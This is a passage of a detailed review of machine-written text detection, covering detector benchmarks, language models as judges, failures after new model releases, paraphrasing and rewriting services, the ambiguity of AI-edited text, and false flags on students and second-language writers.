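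In 2024 Liam Dugan and colleagues published RAID, a much larger benchmark for comparing detectors on the same texts. SQ Magazine reports that it covered 12 detectors and more than 6 million machine texts, and that disguised machine text easily evaded the detectors.

### Human readers

Some people have become good detectors too. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's writing from human writing. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

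Experience probably explains much of the contrast, but the writing had also changed. GPT-3 was a base model, while by 2025 readers were judging post-trained assistants with a recognizable style.

Tewari notes that a panel of readers can outperform automated tools in a controlled setting, but that few people have this skill and individual judgments can be inconsistent. Jabarian and Imas add that expert readers can't keep up with the amount of text institutions may want to check.

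### Four detectors on the same passages

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set of passages of similar length. The researchers then ran all the passages through OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector and three commercial ones, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

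Comparing detectors at the same threshold is misleading because a score of 0.5 from one company's detector doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another's. Jabarian and Imas therefore also used a *policy cap*, the highest FPR an institution will accept. They adjusted each detector's threshold until its FPR met the cap, then measured how much machine text it still caught. The ranges below cover the four models.

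| Detector | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | TPR at a threshold of 0.5 | TPR with FPR capped at 0.5% | TPR with FPR capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 97.3–98.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 99.7–99.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 97.1–99.8% | 0% | 97.1–99.8% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 62.7–97.3% | 77.0–99.2% | 86.3–99.6% |
| GPT-2 detector | 95.0% | 98.2–99.5% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.3–0.6% |

Pangram caught slightly more text under the false positive caps than at a threshold of 0.5, because its false positive rate at 0.5 was below the caps and it could use a lower threshold. Originality.ai improved much more for the same reason, so its default threshold was probably too cautious for most uses.

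GPTZero's FPR was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it gave about 14 human passages nearly the maximum score. If so, it could meet a cap of 0.5% only by flagging nothing, which would explain its odd result of 0%. GPTZero says that the researchers used the wrong field of its API for the AI probability. That is plausible, since a field with coarse scores would produce this pattern. In the company's own rerun of the benchmark, GPTZero was 99.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai. Whether or not the company is right about the field, the gap between 0% and 97% reflects the scores that Jabarian and Imas received more than GPTZero's ability to recognize machine text.

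The test was also too small for the strictest cap tested, a false positive rate of 0.01%. One false flag among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram's result for the 0.01% cap includes one.

About half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and a few of these had lost all their full stops. Their age or formatting might also have made them easier for a detector to recognize. But Pangram did nearly as well on restaurant and product reviews. With a separate threshold for each genre, its FPR never exceeded 1% and it caught at least 98% of the machine text.

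It also worked well on passages of fewer than 50 words, where its FPR was at most 2.5% and it usually caught more than 90% of the machine text. That is much better than the chance-level results on social media posts about disasters, which Zhou and Zhan generated with a model they had fine-tuned for the task. Short text from an ordinary assistant may still have enough of the assistant's style to be detected.

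Other evaluations were less favourable. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as its length and the variety of its vocabulary. The classifiers did well on the benchmark they were trained for but much worse on other collections and on text from other models. The most influential features also differed between benchmarks, so the classifiers had partly learned to tell the collections apart. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) found that detector rankings depended heavily on the dataset and the metric, and that detectors did poorly on new human texts in high-risk fields.

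The harshest assessment came from researchers who tested commercial detectors for a security conference in May 2026. "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions," said Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Florida's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026). One reason was that a simple change to the language model made the detectors almost useless. This result shows the effect of deliberate evasion, which can succeed even when detectors recognize nearly all ordinary output.

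### Language models as detectors

Prompted language models have improved at detection even faster than specialized detectors. In a study published in September 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models as judges on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from each model, mostly 150 to 300 words long. The error rates show how the oldest judges could be almost useless despite being right about half the time.

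| Judges released in | FPR | TPR on text from 2023–early 2024 models | TPR on text from 2024–25 models | TPR on text from 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 13.0% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.1% |
| 2024–25 | 36.5% | 60.1% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 86.6% |

A human text and a machine text had almost the same chance of being flagged by the oldest judges.

The last column gives some support to the idea that machine writing is getting harder to detect. Judges from 2026 missed about 6% of text from the middle generation of models and 13% of text from their own generation. But these are averages. The weaker judges had more trouble with new text, while the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was hardly affected and was 99.2% accurate across all the generators.

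Yuan and colleagues also found that models had no consistent advantage in recognizing their own writing. Some were significantly better at recognizing their own text than other models' text, and others were significantly worse. An earlier study of six models, by contrast, had reported that models recognize their own output best.

The improvement has more than one possible cause. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs points out that early chatbots learned from text collected before machine writing was common on the web, so they had seen few examples of what they were asked to recognize. Later models have seen far more, but they are also more capable in general, so comparing generations can't show which change mattered more.

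In September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could compete with commercial detectors at recognizing machine-written prose. Desai and colleagues extended this work in December by asking 72 models whether a person or a machine wrote the prose in each of 860 documents, and whether a person or a machine supplied the ideas. Random guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time.

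GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 27%. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 91%. The best openly released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 63%, about the same as the closed models a year earlier.

Desai and colleagues ran ten of the models on the full collection of more than 36,000 documents, where Gemini 4 Carbon had a TPR of 97% at an FPR of 0.01%. They measured the FPR on human texts after removing everything that wasn't in English, along with some old web pages that seemed to contain machine translations or added summaries. Removing those pages is reasonable, because a flag on one may well be correct. But an institution that checks real submissions can't leave out difficult texts, so its FPR may be higher.

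Many of the test collections had been public for some time and could have been in the judges' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested the judges on 200 stories that people published, or models generated, after the judges' training cutoff. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction, so memorization explains little of the result.

Claude Fable 5.2 also identified the correct laboratory for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. But it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

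The earlier Opus 5.5 correctly identified the laboratory even behind two models released after it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. So part of a laboratory's style can carry over from one version to the next, which helps a detector that hasn't seen the latest model. Style can also change suddenly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most texts by Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 to Moonshot, but attributed nearly all texts by the next version, K3, to Claude.

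The same judges can often name a human author, which threatens anonymity but does little to help a teacher. Their success depends on how much of the author's writing the model has seen. In a set of 91 stories, all by writers Opus 5.5 had rated as unknown to it, the model named none of the writers, and most students would be unknown to it too.

### When a new model arrives

A detector can have high average accuracy across many models and still fail completely on one of them. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, looked for such failures by tracking detectors across three years of model releases.

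Nakajima and Mizuno started with 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. They then had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each one. A model first reduced the abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them. The human and machine abstracts therefore had the same content, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning which topics people write about. They also converted quotation marks, dashes and symbols to the same plain forms before training their own detectors.

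Each detector was a version of RoBERTa that learned from 3,164 human abstracts and the same number of rewrites. To set its threshold, they used about 31,000 other *PNAS* abstracts and chose the score that gave an FPR of 1%. They compared four ways of maintaining a detector:

- **Current version only.** The detector learned from the version it was judging. The median TPR across the 23 versions was 99.9%.
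- **Past and current versions.** It also learned from the same company's earlier versions. The median was 99.3%.
- **Past versions only.** It had no text from the version it was judging, which is the usual position just after a release. For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, the TPR stayed above 85%, with a median of 95.4%. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta.
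- **No updates.** It learned from the company's earliest version in the study and nothing else. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, but one trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8.

A TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1% is barely better than flagging texts at random. But a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% of them, so the TV between Muse-Glimmer's abstracts and the human ones must be at least about 0.96. Muse-Glimmer's writing differed from that of Meta's earlier models but was still far from human writing.

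Nakajima and Mizuno traced these failures to vocabulary. For each pair of versions, they compared how often each word appeared, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The calculation averages the two sets of word frequencies, finds the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each set from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, the answer runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. (For the two columns of the hotel table, treating each reply as a single word, it is about 0.1.)

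The further apart two versions' vocabularies were, the less well a detector trained on one worked on the other (rank correlation −0.85 over all 253 pairs). Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, the two versions on which detection had collapsed, were also the furthest in vocabulary from any predecessor by the same company. This doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, since other habits may change at the same time. Vocabulary distance could still be a useful warning sign, because a detector company can calculate it from just a sample of a new model's output.

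Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three most recent OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. A journal that retrained its detector only on the latest models would start missing text from older ones, which people can still use and whose output remains in the published literature.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering every version at once. In one, they ran all 23 detectors on each abstract and flagged it if any detector did. This caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites from each version but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the false positive rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The mistakes overlapped, but the actual rate was still too high for the method to be usable.

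In the other, they trained a single detector on a mixture of all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and usually caught nearly all the rewrites, but it missed 34% of those by Muse-Glimmer. To keep the comparison fair, this detector had no more training text than the others, so each version supplied only about 138 examples. A detector trained on all the available rewrites still missed 38% of Muse-Glimmer's, and its results varied more from one run to the next.

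A better compromise was to run the 23 detectors together but raise their thresholds until the combination flagged about as few human abstracts as the single detector did. The median TPR was then 99.3%, but the combination still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

These were small detectors with little training data, so a commercial product might have performed better. Nakajima and Mizuno sent 400 rewrites by each version to Pangram 3.3.2, the company's standard detector in September 2026. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, an FPR of 0.02%. The share of rewrites it labeled fully human, the only result they counted as a miss, ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

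GPT-5, one of the two versions that had defeated the detectors trained on its predecessors, was the easiest for Pangram to catch. By then GPT-5 had been out for about a year, while Muse-Glimmer was the newest model in the study. This fits the idea that detectors recover once their developers have seen enough of a new model's text. But age can't be the whole explanation, because across all 23 versions, release date was not significantly related to how often Pangram missed a version. Pangram also missed more of the rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

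Older public detectors did even worse. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two others, none of them trained on these abstracts, each missed more than two thirds of every version's rewrites at a false positive rate of 1%. In its developers' own tests two years earlier, Binoculars had caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a much lower false positive rate.

### Why the two studies of 2026 disagree

Pangram missed up to 80% of a model's output in one study from October 2026, but caught 97% in another from December. Both results can be correct because the tests differed in at least four ways.

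The most important difference is in the texts. The 97% is for documents in which a model supplied both the ideas and the prose, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites kept the content of a human abstract. Desai and colleagues also included documents for which a person had supplied the ideas. The leading closed models recognized machine prose in 77% to 81% of these, compared with about 96% to 99% of fully machine-written documents. ProseLens, a detector trained to judge prose, recognized it in only 48% of the documents with human ideas. Some of these documents had received only a light edit, which makes their label debatable. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on this group, because the company defines AI-assisted text differently.

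Nakajima and Mizuno also tested an older version of the detector, Pangram 3.3.2, which the company retired on September 30, while Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1. Muse-Glimmer came out only in August, so version 3.3.2 may not have been trained on its text. Abstracts of 250 words or fewer also give any detector less text to analyze than the other study's documents, which averaged 751 words.

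A smaller test by the research group Epoch AI helps separate these explanations, because it used the same Pangram version as Nakajima and Mizuno. Epoch AI collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a short, plain request and another 297 imitating a particular author's style.

| Detector | FPR | TPR, plain request | TPR, imitated style | TPR, imitated style, scientific writing only |
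|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% | 76% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | over 99% | 82% | 71% |

Pangram 3.3.2 therefore detected all the machine text in one setting and missed a quarter of it in another. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. The version was the same throughout, so an outdated detector can't explain the difference. Machine text was clearly harder to detect when the model followed a human text closely, and scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts were scientific writing that closely followed human texts.

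It is therefore unclear how much the newer Pangram version contributed. Running Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the rewritten abstracts would test this directly, but neither study did so. Pangram became better at detecting GPT 5.4 text after its May 2026 update, which suggests that a new version can help a lot.

It is also hard to say which study is closer to real use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could measure false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but not how many machine-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Almost any real collection has the same problem. If most people paste in a short request and submit the reply, the TPR should be close to the high figures. If they write a draft and have a model redo it, which seems more likely among scientists, the October results are the better guide.

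### How the early predictions turned out

In 2019 OpenAI found that larger versions of GPT-2 were harder to detect, and expected detection to get harder as models grew. Yuan and colleagues found slight support for this, since text from the models of 2026 was somewhat harder to recognize than older text. But detectors improved much more than the text did. The best judges of 2026 make fewer errors on text from far more capable models than OpenAI's first detector made on text from GPT-2.

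When OpenAI released its second detector in 2023, it said it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long term, and this is still unclear. That detector had a TPR of 26% and an FPR of 9%. Within three years, other detectors had reached a TPR of 97% with almost no false positives, though on different texts.

Soheil Feizi's prediction of the same year, that detectors would fail as human and machine text became alike, has done worse. Earlier detectors failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, but detectors trained on each model's text worked well. It is still unknown whether any detector meets his standard of a 0.01% false positive rate. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 human texts with no false positives, and the largest of these tests used fewer than 10,000.

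Chakraborty and colleagues, who expected detection to remain possible in most settings, were closer to the truth than Feizi, who expected a steady decline. But their theorem concerns the best possible detector, and an institution has to use whatever detector exists when a text arrives. Neither side predicted that a detector could work well for a year and then miss most of the output of a single new model.

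## What paraphrasing and editing do to detection

Many people change a model's text before anyone checks it, some of them specifically to get past a detector. Others write a text themselves and ask a model to improve it. Both practices make detection harder. Someone trying to evade a detector removes the signs of machine writing. When a model has improved a person's own text, the signs may be quite clear, but people dispute what they prove.

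### The experiments of 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model to reword whole paragraphs. They tested it on passages of about 300 tokens from GPT-2 and two larger models, with every detector set to a 1% FPR. The table shows the TPR on GPT-2's text before and after the heaviest rewording.

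| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |

These paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning. A similarity model scored 94% of them as closer to the original than two translations of the same passage of a novel are to each other on average.

Apart from the watermark, though, these detectors performed poorly even before paraphrasing. Two of them caught less than a quarter of GPT-2's unaltered text, and DetectGPT caught 1% or less of the text from the much stronger GPT-3.5. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how paraphrasing would affect a good detector.

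Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence called retrieval, which does not use style. A company stores everything its model writes. To check a text, it searches the store for the closest match and flags the text if the match is close enough. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps most of the content, so the search can still find the source.

With 15 million stored outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, this method caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With one million stored outputs, it had caught 90% of the Wikipedia-style paraphrases, so accuracy may fall further at the scale of a popular chatbot. The method also needs about 50 tokens of text. With 20, it caught less than a quarter of paraphrases.

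The Maryland theorem doesn't cover retrieval, because the company, like the holder of a watermark key, has information that isn't in the text. Krishna and colleagues say, less accurately, that retrieval contradicts the theorem, because retrieval works however human the model's writing becomes.

Retrieval has serious practical limits. Only the model's owner can run it, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* notes, and nobody can run it for a model that people use on their own computers. Retrieval also requires the owner to keep users' conversations, and even a yes-or-no answer could reveal something about what other people have asked.

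Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that the retrieval detector always flagged a human text if the model had previously reworded it. A student who asked a chatbot to polish an essay, disliked the result and handed in the original could be wrongly flagged.

The paper that contains the Maryland theorem also tested repeated paraphrasing by a model. On watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% or 54.6% after one round, depending on the paraphraser, and to below 20% after five. The retrieval detector still caught nearly everything after one round, but only about 60% after five.

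Paraphrasing reduced quality moderately. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases from Krishna and colleagues' model at least four out of five for preserving the content, and 89% at least four for grammar and readability. By the fifth round of paraphrasing, the figure for content was 61%. A chat model preserved content better, with 83% of its paraphrases overall scoring at least four.

Sadasivan and colleagues also report that perplexity rose from 5.2 to 8.7 or 10.5 after five rounds of paraphrasing, which they count as a loss of quality. But simple detectors treat high perplexity as a sign of human writing, so part of the rise may reflect successful evasion rather than worse text. In a more direct check of quality, a model answered questions about the passages with 97% accuracy before paraphrasing and at least 95.5% after it.

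These results don't show why retrieval failed. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that the paraphrases may have lost the original meaning, or they may have kept it and the search missed it. In the first case, the person evading the detector ends up with a worse text.

### Detectors trained on rewritten text

Companies now sell rewriting services that promise to make machine text pass as human, mostly to students. Detector companies have responded by training on the services' output. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, examined 19 such services and paraphrasers. All three authors work for Pangram. They measured the TPR on machine-written academic essays at an FPR of 5%:

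| Detector | Unaltered essays | Rewritten essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| Their detector, trained without rewritten text | 100% | 95.7% |
| Their detector, trained with rewritten text | 100% | 98.3% |

The third row is surprising because a detector trained without any rewritten text still caught nearly all of it. Training on such text therefore added only 2.5 percentage points at this FPR.

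The gain looks much bigger at the detectors' default thresholds, where the TPR rose from 73% to 97%. But the FPR also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more text of every kind, including human writing. Out of 10,000 human-written essays, 340 would have been wrongly flagged instead of 27.

The choice of training examples also affected the false positive rate, which reached 6% when Masrour and colleagues included the output of the clumsier rewriting services. They ran human essays through the services as well and labelled the results as human, so that the detector would learn not to flag text as AI-written just because it had been rewritten.

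Pangram says its newer model, Pangram 4, makes far fewer false positives. It caught 98.83% of texts from 13 rewriting services and had an overall false positive rate of 0.0041%, according to the company's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as more robust to deliberate evasion than Pangram 3.

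Outside researchers found much worse results with an earlier version, Pangram 3.2. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran machine-written and machine-edited abstracts through one commercial service. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero then each flagged about 4% of the abstracts or fewer. A lower threshold would hardly have helped Pangram, whose average score on the recent abstracts had fallen to 0.03 or 0.04 out of 1. Pangram had already replaced version 3.2 when the study came out in August. Pangram (2026) says version 3.3, released in May, was better at catching rewritten text.

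*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, October 2026) uses a public leaderboard in which 11 commercial services each rewrote 33 machine-written texts, and seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that each result was human. The average probability ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 across the services, and was at least 0.6 for nine of them.

The service that Karr and colleagues tested had the lowest average, 0.13. It evaded detection almost completely in one study and mostly failed in another. The texts and detectors differed, and the service's settings may have too, but one good result doesn't carry over to other conditions.

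An average over seven detectors can also hide a very good one. If a service always fooled six detectors and never fooled the seventh, its average would be 6/7, or about 0.86. Nine of the 11 services scored low enough that one detector could have caught everything. A tenth scored 0.87, just above that limit. For the service that scored 0.96, the average on each detector must have been at least 0.72, so none of the seven could reliably recognize its output.

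Rewriting can also make machine text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), this happened when a small model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's text, apparently because the second model added its own patterns. Newer methods still lower detection sharply, but they usually take some effort or reduce quality somewhat. University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a case that took trivial effort.

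### What rewriting does to the facts

Wang and colleagues checked whether the rewriting preserved numbers, names and quotations. Each of the 11 services changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, some of which were only sample wordings or rhetorical questions. With quotations excluded, the range was 11% to 58%. Each figure is based on 20 documents or fewer, so the ranking of the services is uncertain.

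Services that changed more of the text tended to evade detection better, but the confidence interval includes zero (the correlation between how much a service preserved and how well it evaded was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.08). The two services that detectors caught most easily still altered something in 55% and 45% of documents, so their customers often got damaged text with little protection from detection.

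An openly released rewriting model kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in passages from US government agencies, although it reworded most of the quotations. At a false positive rate of 5%, four older detectors, including Binoculars, caught 5% to 20% of its output. Wang and colleagues also asked a general-purpose model who had produced the text, and it caught 57%. They didn't run the commercial detectors on these passages, so we don't know whether such faithful rewriting would get past the best of them.

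Rewriting also tends to make text less fluent. When Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more fluent of two versions, it preferred the rewritten one 26% of the time for the best group of services and 3% for the worst. With no loss of quality, the figure would be about 50%. Pangram says that its detector catches fluent rewrites more often than clumsy ones, though it sells detection and so benefits from that claim. If the claim is right, people who want well-written text that detectors classify as human have a harder problem than those who only want to avoid detection.

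### When people have a model edit their own writing

Honest editing is probably much more common than evasion. According to Pangram, an OpenAI study found that two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are to modify text the user supplied.

Karr and colleagues tested this case with 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half were from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash edited each abstract to improve the prose. Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, but both flagged many of the edited versions.

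How well the detector did depends on how the edited abstracts are classified. Every flag is a false positive if they are still human texts, while every unflagged abstract is a miss if they are now AI texts.

| Detector and period | Flagged | FPR if they count as human | Miss rate if they count as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.2, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 35.6% |
| Pangram 3.2, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 19.9% |
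| GPTZero, 2013–15 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| GPTZero, 2023–25 | 48.5% | 48.5% | 51.5% |

Pangram is the worse detector on the first reading but the better one on the second. The older abstracts give a cleaner comparison because some recent authors may have used a model.

However the edited abstracts are labeled, the detectors were responding to a real difference in wording produced by a single round of polishing. On the older abstracts, Pangram separated the edited versions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.98. By the Maryland bound, that requires a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between the two sets.

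Older detectors mostly miss this trace. Wang and colleagues report in *ARB* that, at a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of text that came straight from a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Better detectors therefore create a new problem for honest users by detecting help that older ones missed.

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their numbers support this for the detector versions they tested, but "light" understates the editing involved. The instructions were to make the prose better and more human-sounding, with at least some changes required, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model only corrects grammar. They also didn't check whether the rewriting service preserved the scientific meaning, as a dishonest author would presumably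 have to.

Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised AI scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. These detectors were partly measuring how polished the writing was.

*MixDetect* (2026) estimates, word by word, how much a model has edited a text. Its estimate rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited machine text, and hardly changed when one person edited another's writing.

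### What counts as AI text

Some benchmarks label any human text that has passed through a model as AI, however light the edits. Dycke and colleagues found two benchmarks that label every document AI even though, by their reconstruction, some contain no AI wording. If the label required at least half the tokens to come from a model, roughly a third of the documents in these benchmarks would be labeled human.

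Suppose a researcher writes a 250-word abstract and asks a model to fix the grammar, and the model changes five words, or 2% of the text. The abstract is AI text under the first definition, because a model processed it, but human text under the second, because a person wrote 98% of the words. If a benchmark contained a hundred abstracts like this one and a detector labeled them all human, its true positive rate would be zero under the first definition, while its false positive rate would be a perfect zero under the second.

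Commercial detectors set a threshold on the amount of editing. Pangram built its training set by having models carry out 303 different editing requests on human texts, then labelled the results by how much the model had edited and trained the detector to give a score from 0 to 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses an open version of this method and treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and higher ones as AI-generated. Pangram (2026) reports that its own product has used four labels, with separate ones for light and moderate assistance.

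This is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, but a text near a cutoff can still change class after a trivial edit. *MixDetect* also combines two different things in one score by multiplying the scope of the editing by its intensity. A text that a model edited lightly across 80% of its length, at an intensity of 0.25, would get the same score of 0.2 as a text with one fifth completely rewritten, though a teacher might well allow only the light editing.

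Many rules on AI use depend on what the model was asked to do, which is harder still to infer from the text. Dycke and colleagues had the full writing history of their documents, so they could test detectors against such a rule. Pangram and GPTZero had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.91 when judging whether most of a document came from a model. F1 combines the share of AI text caught with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. When the rule allowed language polishing but no other AI sentences, both scores fell to about 0.25. The detectors flagged more than half of the sentences the rule permitted.

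More training might improve these scores, but it can't remove the underlying ambiguity. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers who end up with identical wording. One let a model construct the argument and accepted it uncritically, while the other developed it through a long and critical exchange. Because the final texts are identical, no detector could use them to tell the two cases apart.

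### Who can still get past a detector

Paraphrasing alone no longer generally defeats detection. In 2023, one heavy rewording was enough to defeat a detector such as DetectGPT, but by 2025 a detector that had never trained on rewritten text could catch most of it. Pangram 4's reported result suggests that many people who pay for rewriting services would now be caught too, but the result still needs an independent test on texts like Karr and colleagues' abstracts.

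People who are willing to work at it can still evade detection. At least one commercial service got past all seven detectors on the October leaderboard, and Ponde and colleagues' theorem allows for complete evasion under strong assumptions. A subscription costs too little to stop many people. Checking the result is a larger burden, because a changed figure or a misquoted source can be worse for the author than being flagged by a detector. Scientists and journalists have to care about such errors, though spammers may not.

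The person also has to choose a method without knowing which detector someone will use, or when. A student may only need to get past the detector version a school runs this week, but anyone can check a published paper again with a later version.

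## Who is wrongly flagged

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the essays it flags if few of the essays it checks are machine-written. Schnell gives an example with 10,000 essays, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays were machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right.

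The best detectors of 2026 have much lower FPRs. Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, a rate of 0.02%. At that rate, the detector in Schnell's example would wrongly flag about two essays, and 98% of its flags would be right. The table gives the share of flags that are right when the TPR is 95%.

| Machine-written share of essays | FPR of 5% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.02% |
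|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 83% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 98% |
| 12% | 72% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The third row is loosely based on a survey of British undergraduates cited in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026). In 2026, 12% said they put AI-generated text straight into work they submitted, up from 3% in 2024. The machine-written share of essays is probably lower than 12%, since those students may not do it every time.

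A low TPR does little harm to the share of flags that are correct. If the detector with an FPR of 0.02% caught only 20% of machine essays, 91% of its flags would still be correct if 1% of essays were machine-written. A mistake about the FPR matters more. One false flag in 5,000 human essays is compatible with a true FPR of about 0.1%, which would lower the share of correct flags from 98% to about 90%.

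The number of false flags also depends on how many papers are checked. According to Do, Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in a year. The university calculated that Turnitin's AI detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers if it had checked them all at its reported false positive rate of about 1%. At a rate of 0.02%, it would have wrongly flagged 15.

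A student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag at a false positive rate of 1%, and a 0.8% chance at 0.02%. This assumes that every essay carries the same independent risk. If the errors cluster on certain writers, fewer students get a false flag, but those who do may get several.

### The 2023 finding on second-language writers

The best-known evidence of clustering comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. The TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of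 about 5%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the false flags to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which lowers the text's perplexity, and many early detectors flagged low-perplexity text. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average FPR fell to 11.6%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. A flag on an edited essay isn't clearly a mistake, because a model had worked on it. But ChatGPT edited both sets and the rates moved in opposite directions, so its involvement can't fully explain the changes, and vocabulary did affect these detectors.

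It is less certain how much of the original gap came from language background. The two groups also differed in age, country and task, and exam answers may be formulaic whoever writes them. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

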